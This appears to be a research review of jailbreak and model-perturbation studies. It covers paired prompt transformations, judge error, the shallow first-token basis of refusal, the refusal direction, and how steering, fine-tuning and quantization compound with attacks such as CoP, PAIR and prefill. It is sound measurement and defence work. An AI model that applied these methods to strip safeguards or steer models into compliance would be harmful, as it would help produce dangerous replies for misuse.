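In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompt attacks to test whether two weaknesses are always worse than one. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests using twelve transformations, such as translating the request, disguising its characters or placing it in a fictional story. They applied all 132 ordered pairs of different transformations to 520 requests and sent the resulting prompts to three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

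Most of the transformations were weak on their own. Their average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.9% on the DeepSeek model and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The fictional story was an exception, with rates between 46.6% and 69.9%.

Bugnot and colleagues counted a pair of transformations as successful only if both remained recognizable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either transformation alone. They used language models to check the first condition, and these models were 91.67% accurate on 266 prompts that the researchers had labeled by hand. For each target model, they also excluded pairs that left too few prompts with both transformations intact. The cutoff was the median, which was 134 of the 520 prompts for the DeepSeek model.

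Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs succeeded (roughly 7 to 18 pairs), depending on the model. No pair did better than both of its parts on all three models.

Pairs of transformations failed in several ways. When the first disguised a request's characters, the second usually had nothing to work on, so most of these chains produced no prompts with both transformations intact. Chains that combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with one of four other transformations succeeded only 0.76% of the time, even though they kept both intact in an average of 338 prompts. Adding a fictional story to a weaker transformation often raised its success rate, but the story worked better alone. Comparing the chain only with its weaker part would make this look like amplification.

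The figure of 5% to 14% is a rough estimate of how often combining attacks helps. It counts the excluded pairs, about half of the total, as failures, so the share among the remaining pairs was roughly twice as high. The success rate for a pair covers only the prompts that kept both transformations, while the rate for a single transformation covers all 520. If the prompts that stayed intact happened to involve milder requests, the pairs would look better than they were. Any improvement counted, however small. With 134 prompts and a success rate of 15%, the standard error is about three points, so some pairs may have come out ahead by chance. The study also has no success rate for direct requests, so the sum of the gains and the multiplied odds can't be calculated.

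Its attacker is deliberately simple. It applies the two transformations in a fixed order and never uses the model's replies to choose the next step, which excludes methods such as PAIR and TAP. Bugnot and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on the threat. A real attacker could try many pairs and keep the best. Because a single good pair is enough, a model on which 7 pairs outperform their individual transformations may be nearly as easy a target as one on which 18 do. Finding that pair still takes some work, since a pair that helps against one model may not help against another.

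The results show that combining does not always help, but they are weaker evidence of how often a perturbation and a prompt attack compound. Much of the interference arose because one transformation damaged the text that another had to rewrite. Perturbing the model does not change the prompt, so it cannot interfere in that way, although it might make the model worse at following the prompt.

### Ceilings and floors

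An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, and this ceiling effect limits how large an interaction an experiment can detect. In the Llama 3 example, steering added 32 points on direct requests, but it could add at most 27 points to the attack's success rate. Even if the combination had succeeded on every request, it would have fallen 5 points short of the sum of the two separate gains, so the experiment could not have found synergy by that measure.

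A ceiling can also hide differences between perturbations. If a strong attack already succeeds on 95% of requests, a harmless perturbation and a damaging one may both give success rates close to 100%. Someone who tested only under that attack might conclude that the two perturbations hardly differ, even though the damaging one makes the model far more likely to comply with direct requests.

Errors by the judge can lower the highest jailbreak rate a test can measure. If the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of harmful replies in every test, as it did in its labeled test set, a model that complied with every request would have a measured jailbreak rate of only 83.6%.

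A similar problem occurs when compliance rates are very low. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the direct requests, so the measured background odds are zero and the multiplied-odds formula can't be used. If a model complies with none of 400 requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, and the expected joint rate depends heavily on where in that range the true rate lies.

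A researcher can avoid the ceiling by using a weaker attack, or by giving a strong one fewer attempts, so that success rates fall nearer the middle of the scale. This makes an interaction easier to detect, but the results are a poorer guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, so testing at full strength is also worthwhile.

### Small samples

Xiong and colleagues also tested PAIR on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only 50 requests. Steering doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, or from 5 requests to 10. The evidence for a real effect is strongest if all five original successes recurred and five new ones appeared. Even then, if steering had no effect and each of the five changed verdicts was equally likely to go either way, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. If some of the original successes disappeared, the evidence is weaker. The result agrees with the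 larger CoP experiment, but it would not be convincing on its own.

Measuring an interaction takes a larger sample than comparing two rates, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two. Suppose the rates are all near 50% and each comes from a separate sample. With 50 requests per cell, the difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains has a 95% margin of error of about 28 points. With 400 per cell, the margin is about 10 points. An interaction of 15 points could matter a great deal to a host, but the smaller experiment would probably miss it. Using the same requests in all four cells usually helps, because differences in difficulty between requests then largely cancel out.

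A researcher who tests 132 combinations and reports the best one will tend to exaggerate its effect, because the best result is usually partly due to luck. Retesting that combination on new requests gives a fairer estimate.

### How judge errors affect the comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a success rate. If the true rate is α, the judge detects a share TPR of the harmful replies, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, then on average:

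measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If TPR and FPR are the same in all four cells, the gap between the joint rate and the sum of the gains is multiplied by TPR − FPR but keeps its direction. However, the same judge errors can create a gap between the joint rate and the independence baseline where none exists. Suppose the true rates are 0% for direct requests, 50% for each weakness alone and 75% for both, as independence implies. A judge that misses a fifth of the harmful replies and never flags a safe one would report 0%, 40%, 40% and 60%. The independence baseline from these figures is 64%, so the two weaknesses would seem to interfere slightly.

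The problem is worse if the judge's error rates differ between cells. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of safe ones on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. In a four-cell experiment, the perturbation and the attack may each change the style of the replies, and therefore the judge's error rates, and the joint cell contains both changes.

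Xiong and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as their judge, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found to be little better than guessing on difficult replies. Judge errors could explain the entire excess over independence in the Llama 3 example only if the true joint rate were 82% and the judge flagged about 60% of the safe replies in that cell as harmful. On direct requests without steering, it flagged at most about 4% of the safe replies, since the measured rate there was 4%. Such a large difference in error rates seems unlikely, but only human labels could rule it out.

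Adding more judges is not a reliable solution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some requests, judges agreed almost unanimously on the replies and were consistently wrong. Correcting for false alarms can also change which attack appears most successful. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the correction. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. In a four-cell experiment, this means having people label a sample of replies from every cell.

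### Changed verdicts and changed rates

A single request that the original model refused and the perturbed model answered is not evidence that the success rate changed. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies of three small models, which barely differ from the originals, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. The overall rates hardly moved because the changes went in both directions and largely canceled out.

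Verdicts can change even when nobody has altered the model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times each, with random sampling turned off. The verdict still varied on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes part of this to tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic, and part to the judge. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 9 of these.

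A model's decisions are most likely to change where the original model was already unsure. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined this for models that choose between set answers. One of the original models gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the test questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on how the researchers quantized the model. If refusals behave similarly, a list with many borderline requests will produce many changed verdicts under almost any perturbation.

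Counting the changes in each direction can separate a real effect from this background. Suppose a perturbation changes the verdict on 40 of 400 requests. If 20 go from refusal to compliance and 20 go the other way, a tenth of the verdicts have changed but the success rate has not. If 30 go toward compliance and 10 toward refusal, the rate has risen by 5 points. McNemar's test, which Kaya uses, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way. For 30 against 10, that probability is about 0.2%, so the perturbation probably had a real effect on the rate, even though 10 of the changes, taken individually, look like improvements in safety.

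## Why a small loss of safety margin can matter so much

If refusal depends on whether an internal score crosses a threshold, a change can bring a model much closer to that threshold without causing many harmful replies. This shrinks the safety margin, the distance a prompt attack has to cover. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering reduces this margin by making the model less likely to open its reply with a refusal, and the same could be true of other perturbations. The idea draws on findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and heavily on one direction in the model's activations.

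### The first few tokens

Safety-trained models begin most of their refusals in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested small chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma on 330 harmful requests, and each model began its reply with one or two stock phrases over 96% of the time. The researchers then had the base models, which had no safety training, continue replies that began with similar phrases. Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Even a model without safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making those openings likely.

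Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave to each token in a set of harmful replies. The models differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones, which suggests that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. A reply's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so making the first token unlikely is enough to make the whole harmful reply unlikely, even if every later probability stays the same. Ordinary training also provides few examples that would teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that preference optimization could penalize.

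The weakness appears under prefill, where someone else writes the first words of the model's reply. When the reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued it 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect.

Two interventions suggest that the opening tokens cause the weakness. In the first, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2.8% for the five-token prefill, and from 36.5% to 18.4% for attacks that append computed characters to the request. Some of this gain may come from extra safety training, since about half of the training used ordinary refusals with no harmful opening. The second intervention provides stronger evidence. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised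 the ASR from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the researchers strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens and weakly penalized changes to later ones.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven billion parameters. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it also shows that safety training doesn't have to be. Its method trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding whether to answer, and the trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment. Models also retain information about harm after they start to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and found that a simple classifier could detect the harm from the model's activations at that marker. Detection became easier as the replies got longer. However,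 this information normally has little influence on the next token.

### The refusal direction

A model's activations at a given layer form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

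r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

They did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, choosing the most effective vector for each. Removing the component along *r* from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that it could be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the same kind of direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

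Arditi and colleagues also link the direction to the first tokens. To test candidate directions quickly, they measured the log-odds that the model's first token would be one that usually starts a refusal. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at a probability of 50% and negative below it. Removing the chosen direction lowered the log-odds, and adding it raised them.

Prompt attacks can also shift a model's activations along the refusal direction. On a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, appending an attack string to 128 harmful requests reduced the activations' alignment with this direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left the alignment high. If a small change to the model also reduces this alignment, the change and the prompt attack reduce the same safety margin. However, this part of the study tested only one attack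 string on one small model.

Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization method to find sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Every positive combination of the directions in a set also controls refusal. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense, because removing one barely changes how strongly another appears in the activations. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together caused more harmful replies than removing the single direction from earlier work.

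The original experiments also suggest that refusal may not depend on one direction alone. With that direction removed, the smallest Llama 2 chat model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with the prompt, which includes safety instructions.

Several directions can still act like a single score. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, impossible tasks and vague questions. Many of the directions were far from parallel, yet adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals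 of incomplete or unsupported requests in place. A single score therefore seems a reasonable approximation for harmful requests.

Recognizing harm and refusing may be separate processes in a model. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal, and some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A small change to the model could therefore make refusal less likely by weakening either the recognition of harm or the refusal itself.

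### The threshold model

Suppose that each request has a score *s*, and that the chance of compliance is a logistic function of it:

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = s₀ + u + v

*s₀* is the score for a direct request to the original model, *u* is how much the perturbation shifts that score, and *v* is how much the prompt attack shifts it. A score of zero means a 50% chance of compliance, and the safety margin is how far the score is below zero.

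The logistic curve assumes very little, because any probability can be written as log-odds. The main assumption is that *u* and *v* add, so the perturbation shifts the score by the same amount whatever the prompt. This has some basis in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which models refusal as a weighted sum of activations that has to exceed a threshold, so two changes to the activations contribute separately. But in real models, later layers transform the activations in ways that don't preserve sums, so the two effects may not simply add.

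Let *s₀* be −4.6, *u* be 1.5 and *v* be 3:

| | Score | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct request | −4.6 | 1% |
| Perturbation alone | −3.1 | 4% |
| Prompt attack alone | −1.6 | 17% |
| Both | −0.1 | 48% |

If the perturbation and the attack acted independently, the combined rate would be about 20%, and adding their separate gains gives about the same figure. The actual rate is more than twice as high, although neither shift in log-odds makes the other larger. The perturbation adds 3 percentage points on direct requests and 31 under attack because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly flat at 1% and much steeper near 50%. There is no interaction when the baseline is calculated by multiplying odds, since that is the same as adding log-odds.

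The curve flattens again near 100%. If a stronger attack shifts the score by 8 instead of 3, it succeeds 97% of the time on the original model and 99% on the perturbed one. Near 0%, a model with a starting score of −9 complies with 0.2% of requests under the weaker attack, and with 1.1% if it is also perturbed. The perturbation adds less than one harmful reply per hundred attempts, but someone who can make many attempts would still benefit from a rate more than four times as high.

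*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in six models. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on direct requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points under simple template attacks. The Llama 3 results from Xiong and colleagues fit less well, because steering raised the log-odds of success by 2.6 on direct requests but only 1.6 under attack.

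Averaging over requests of different difficulty could explain such a shortfall. Suppose half the requests have a starting score of −2 and the other half −10, with the same shifts as before. The average rates are 6% for direct requests, 19% with the perturbation, 37% with the attack and 46% with both. Multiplying the odds gives a prediction of 68% for the combination, while assuming independence gives 45%. Although the shifts add exactly for every request, the averages look almost independent because the rate for the easy half is close to its maximum and the rate for the hard half has barely risen. An overall rate near the independence baseline is therefore weak evidence against the threshold model. Measuring the rates for easy and hard requests separately would be a better test.

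Separate refusal mechanisms could make the interaction larger than the threshold model predicts. Suppose either of two mechanisms can produce a refusal on its own, and each independently fails on 10% of requests, so the model complies with 1%. A perturbation that raises the first mechanism's failure rate to 40% would alone raise compliance to 4%, and an attack that disables the second would alone raise it to 10%. Together they would raise it to 40%, compared with 13% if their effects were independent and 31% if their effects on the odds multiplied. An attack graph would show this as an AND step, because the attacker has to get past both mechanisms. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found make this possible, but their experiments do not show whether ordinary perturbations and prompts weaken different mechanisms.

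### Random changes to a model

The threshold model would be worrying if almost any disturbance used up the margin. The evidence on random disturbances looks contradictory. Shahani and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaya, found that adding noise to activations weakens safety training, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that four open models kept refusing direct requests when random changes to their weights were small enough. Once the changes passed a certain size, refusals collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. The researchers call the safe region a "safety basin". *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B also kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under small random changes.

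A threshold would produce a flat region with a steep edge. With a threshold, the basin's flat floor is also poor evidence that the margin is intact. If a random change moved the score from −9 to −6, compliance with direct requests would rise from 0.01% to 0.25%, but there would still be about an 82% chance that the model gave no harmful replies to the 80 requests Peng and colleagues used at each point.

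Random changes probably use up little of the safety margin on average, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space usually has only a small component along any given direction. In *d* dimensions, that component is typically 1/√d of the vector's length, or about 1.4% for a model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. A steering vector of the same length with a cosine similarity of −0.3 to the refusal direction would move the activations about twenty times as far along that direction. The comparison is less exact for changes to weights, whose effects pass through many layers.

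Kaya made six versions of each of two small models by adding random errors to their weights, the same size as 4-bit rounding errors. He tested them near the middle of the curve, where small shifts are easier to see. Compliance with jailbreak prompts changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points in individual versions of Llama-3.2-3B, but the average change was close to zero for both models, at −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for a Qwen model tested with prefill. A random change of this size can therefore affect how often a particular copy complies without making models less safe in general.

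The shape of the curve may reconcile this with the harm that Shahani and colleagues found. Suppose noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score of −4.6 by 1.5. Compliance becomes either 4.3% or 0.2%, for an average of 2.3%, more than double the original 1%. Near 50%, close to Llama's starting rate of 45% in Kaya's test, the curve is almost straight, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Such noise could therefore raise average compliance when a model is fairly safe to begin with, but have little average effect when an attack already works about half the time.

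One of Peng and colleagues' results goes against the threshold model. They collected prompts that earlier researchers had designed to jailbreak Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model, and found that slightly changing the weights often made these prompts less successful. So a perturbation that left direct requests unaffected weakened the attack. The Llama 2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model. Because all six had been chosen for working on that model, the success rate had more room to fall than to rise. Still, the effect is plausible, since an attack computed for one exact set of weights may lose part of its shift *v* when the weights change. Assuming that *v* is fixed makes more sense for general templates, and an attacker who adapts to the changed model could find new prompts.

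### Predictions for each kind of change

The common mechanism gives different predictions for the four main kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Vectors that point against the refusal direction weaken refusal, and vectors that point along it strengthen refusal | The overlap with that direction does not predict the effect |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Refusals weaken when training alters the opening tokens or moves activations away from refusal | Refusals weaken while both stay the same |
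| Quantization | Shifts are usually small and can go either way, and verdicts change mainly on borderline requests | Verdicts change just as often on requests far from the threshold |
| Higher sampling temperature | Compliance rises when refusal is the likelier opening and falls when compliance is | Compliance rises equally in both cases |

The prediction for temperature differs because temperature rescales the score. If a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, doubling the temperature halves the score, which is the log-odds of compliance. A score of −4.6 becomes −2.3, which raises compliance from 1% to 9%, but a score of 1.4 becomes 0.7, which lowers compliance from 80% to 67%.

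Models that judge text provide a partial test for quantization. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train on the better ones. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of changed decisions had an original margin less than twice the typical quantization noise. The same calculation failed for some language models acting as judges. One changed 37.6% of its decisions when the noise model predicted 23.6%, and many of the extra changes were in decisions far from the threshold. Refusals could behave like either the reward models or these judges.

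*RefusalGuard* (2026) provides some early support for the fine-tuning prediction. Training on only ten harmful examples caused widespread failures to refuse, but a method that preserves the geometry of refusal in the model's activations kept most refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary data is a different test, because that data contains no harmful replies for the model to copy.

A perturbation that makes a model refuse more often would disprove the claim that every change reduces the safety margin. The threshold model allows for this because *u* can be negative. But a theory that allows shifts either way is only useful if something measured beforehand, such as overlap with the refusal direction, predicts which shift will occur.

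If a perturbation reduces refusals by shrinking the safety margin, harmful requests should produce activations that lie less far along the refusal direction, even if that direction still controls refusal. It would count against this mechanism if the activations lay just as far along the direction as before and the odds of the response opening with a refusal were unchanged, but the model still complied more often. The perturbation would then have to be acting through something else.

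## Steering a model for helpfulness or format

Steering is an unusually direct way to test whether small changes reduce a model's safety margin, because the developer adds a known vector to the activations. A researcher can measure how much that vector overlaps with the refusal direction before steering the model, then check whether refusals change as predicted. Refusals do change as predicted in most models, although steering can also make a prompt attack less successful.

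### How developers build a steering vector

A steering vector comes from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Suppose a developer wants answers in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The developer runs the model on a set of questions with and without an instruction to use JSON, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for the plain questions from the average for the others. The result is a vector *v* that represents the difference. When the model is in use, software replaces each activation *h* at that layer with:

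h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector steers the model, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behavior. A few hundred examples are enough to compute the vector. Because the weights stay the same, a host can turn the vector on for some customers and not others.

Xiong and colleagues built two vectors without using any harmful requests. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 ordinary instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful reply, and extracted the main direction that separates the two. For the JSON vector, they used 400 questions with and without the formatting instruction. Its strength depends on the prompt:

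h + cu, where c = z̄ − h · u

Here *u* is the JSON vector scaled to length one, h · u is how far the activation already lies along *u*, and z̄ is the average of h · u over prompts that ask for JSON. The addition moves every activation to z̄ along *u*, so the activation for a prompt that already asks for JSON hardly changes.

Both vectors worked as intended. On 100 harmless requests, the compliance vector cut refusals from 18% to 1% for Google's Gemma-7B-it, from 9% to 6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 2% to 0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

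### More harmful replies, with and without an attack

The researchers then sent the 400 HarmBench requests to each version of the three models, first directly and then through the automated attack CoP. These are the attack success rates:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, original model | 0% | 2% | 3.25% |
| Direct requests, compliance vector | 16% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
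| Direct requests, JSON vector | 11.5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| CoP, original model | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| CoP, compliance vector | 94.25% | 81.25% | 93.5% |
| CoP, JSON vector | 88.75% | 79.5% | 90.25% |

For Llama 3, compliance steering removed 2 refusals per hundred harmless requests but added about 36 harmful replies per hundred harmful requests. The JSON result is more surprising, since a request for a data format has no obvious connection to safety.

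Xiong and colleagues may have made the compliance vector's effect worse by the way they chose its strength. They tried several strengths on Llama 3, looking for one that gave good answers to ordinary questions and few refusals, which they measured on harmful questions. A developer who tested only harmless requests might have chosen a weaker setting.

Steering also reduced refusals on SorryBench, a second list of harmful requests, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. According to one judge, the original Llama 3 refused 25% of these requests and the compliance-steered version refused 11%. According to another, the figures were 86% and 30%. With JSON steering, refusals fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points on each model, according to the second judge.

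### Is steering a force multiplier?

The full results from Xiong and colleagues allow a check of their phrase "force multiplier" for each combination of model and vector:

| Model and vector | Points added to direct requests | Points added to CoP | Independence baseline | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, compliance | 16 | 17.25 | 81% | 94.25% |
| Llama 2, JSON | 11.5 | 11.75 | 80% | 88.75% |
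| Llama 3, compliance | 36.5 | 10.25 | 82% | 81.25% |
| Llama 3, JSON | 18 | 8.5 | 76% | 79.5% |
| Gemma, compliance | 22.25 | 22.5 | 78% | 93.5% |
| Gemma, JSON | 12.25 | 19.25 | 75% | 90.25% |

On Llama 2 and Gemma, all four rates of harmful replies with steering and an attack combined are well above the independence baseline. But in three of the four cases, steering added almost exactly as many harmful replies under attack as it did without one, so the two effects were additive. The exception is JSON steering on Gemma, which added 7 points more under attack than without one, a difference barely outside the margin of error.

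Until someone reruns the experiment, Llama 3 is poor evidence that steering and CoP compound, because the researchers report two different joint rates for it. The earlier calculation used the 93% in their table on repairing the vector, which is 11 points higher than independence would predict. Their table of full results gives 81.25% for the same combination, and with that figure the excess disappears.

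The other two attacks, PAIR and TAP, give an even weaker result. The researchers tried them only on Llama 2, with 50 requests. JSON steering raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 14% and TAP's from 20% to 26%, while independence predicts about 20% and 29%. Compliance steering raised PAIR to 20% and TAP to 34%, against predictions of 24% and 33%. The shortfalls for JSON are only two or three requests, so they could easily be due to chance, but they do count against the simple threshold model, which predicts a success rate above 60% for PAIR.

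The best support for the phrase "force multiplier" comes from two more models, each tested on 50 requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, compliance steering raised the success rate of direct requests from 0% to 6% and that of CoP from 62% to 84%, about 20 points above the independence baseline. In a version of Llama 3 with additional training against jailbreaks, steering raised the rate for direct requests from 0% to 2% and the rate for CoP from 52% to 70%, 17 points above the baseline. The excess is probably real for GPT-OSS-20B but is within the margin of error for the Llama model. Someone who tested either model only with direct requests would have seen almost nothing wrong.

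GPT-OSS-20B is also the newest model in this work. The three main models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about eight billion parameters, so these effects may not be the same size in the much larger models companies were selling in late 2026.

### What changes inside the model

Xiong and colleagues first looked for the cause in the opening of the reply. They compared the probabilities that the original and steered models gave to each token in 125 harmful replies written by another model. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For both vectors, the divergence was highest over the first few tokens, which refusals depend on, and then quickly leveled off.

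This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because the divergence would also spike if steering made refusals more likely or swapped one harmless opening for another. JSON steering should change the first token anyway, since JSON usually begins with a bracket. The steered models did open with agreement or the start of a JSON structure where the originals had refused, but this evidence comes from only a few sample replies.

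The researchers also examined the model's activations. In the original Llama 3, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests at every layer. The researchers plotted the activations at a late layer in two dimensions and drew a line between the two groups. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests onto the harmless side of the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%.

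If the model refuses when a weighted sum w · h is high enough, then adding αv to h changes that sum by αw · v. A negative change makes refusal less likely whatever the request. The plot is a rough guide to this, because it was drawn with t-SNE, which distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues call the line only illustrative. The share of requests that cross the line is also evidently a poor measure of lost safety, since the two percentages are nearly equal but compliance steering produced about twice as many harmful replies to direct requests as JSON steering did.

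### Vectors for unrelated behaviors

Li and colleagues measured how much steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction. They built vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, using multiple-choice questions that differed only in the letter of the answer. They added each vector at several positive and negative strengths to six models: the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each version 100 harmful requests, both directly and through two simple templates, one that forbids the usual wording of a refusal and one that dictates how the reply should begin.

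Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's purpose was a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs made them less successful.

Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, the researchers calculated how fast the success rate rose with steering strength:

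slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

They compared this slope with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. Vectors that pointed against refusal raised the success rate, and those that pointed along it lowered it. For the template that dictates the opening, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The relationship was sometimes weaker for other prompts, with 61% explained for direct requests to Qwen 14B and 64% for the other template on Gemma. Each of these figures is based on only nine vectors.

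The slope was steepest in the largest model, and Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. However, cosine similarity does not measure a vector's length. Qwen 14B has larger activations than the smaller models at the layers used for steering, so a strength of 1 may simply have added a longer vector.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much it changes the success rate, but appears to explain only part of that change. When Li and colleagues removed the component along this direction from each vector, the average change in the success rate shrank by only about 15% to 25% in five of the models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. If that component were the main cause, removing it should have eliminated most of the change. Vectors that overlap with the refusal direction may also tend to overlap with other directions that control refusal, or later layers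 may rebuild the missing component.

Llama 3.1 is a clearer exception. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered its 8-billion-parameter version toward and away from three behaviors. Under several attacks, steering in either direction made the model less safe. A single refusal score can't explain this, because reversing a vector that points against refusal should make it point toward refusal.

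Even steering in a random direction can weaken a model's refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports this effect for direct requests to several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3. Random vectors usually overlap very little with the refusal direction, so the cause may be the strength of the steering or the number of directions that affect refusal.

### A missing figure

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with Qwen 14B. The model complied with 4% of requests in its original state, 42% with self-awareness steering, and 80% with steering and a simple attack. The example leaves out the rate for the attack alone, so nobody can calculate the interaction from it. But the other three rates do show what the missing one would have to be:

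| Yardstick | The combination exceeds it if the attack alone succeeds on less than |
|---|---|
| Independence baseline | 67% of requests |
| Sum of the gains | 42% |
| Multiplied odds | 19% |

Li and Kasneci tested the same model without steering under six attacks, including both templates, and none succeeded more than 20.6% of the time. They used a different judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The combination still very probably exceeds the first two yardsticks, but it is too close to the third to tell whether it exceeds that one.

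The 42% for steering alone looks too high. Li and colleagues report that steering usually changed the rate on direct requests by less than 15 points, and Li and Kasneci found that self-awareness steering at the highest strength raised it by only 8.1 points on this model. If the true rate for steering alone is lower, the interaction is larger, because steering alone accounts for fewer of the failures.

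### When compounding and canceling both occur

A change in the attack success rate can show an interaction even when the original rates are missing. If steering adds more harmful replies under attack than it does on direct requests, the success rate with both steering and the attack must exceed the sum of their separate gains. It also exceeds the independence baseline as long as the attack works better than a direct request, because if the two were independent, steering would add less under attack than on direct requests.

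Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this pattern in all four small models they tested. They steered the models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then sent harmful requests, both directly and with 25 jailbreak prompts. Because the jailbreak prompts were fixed, any increase in success came from the steering.

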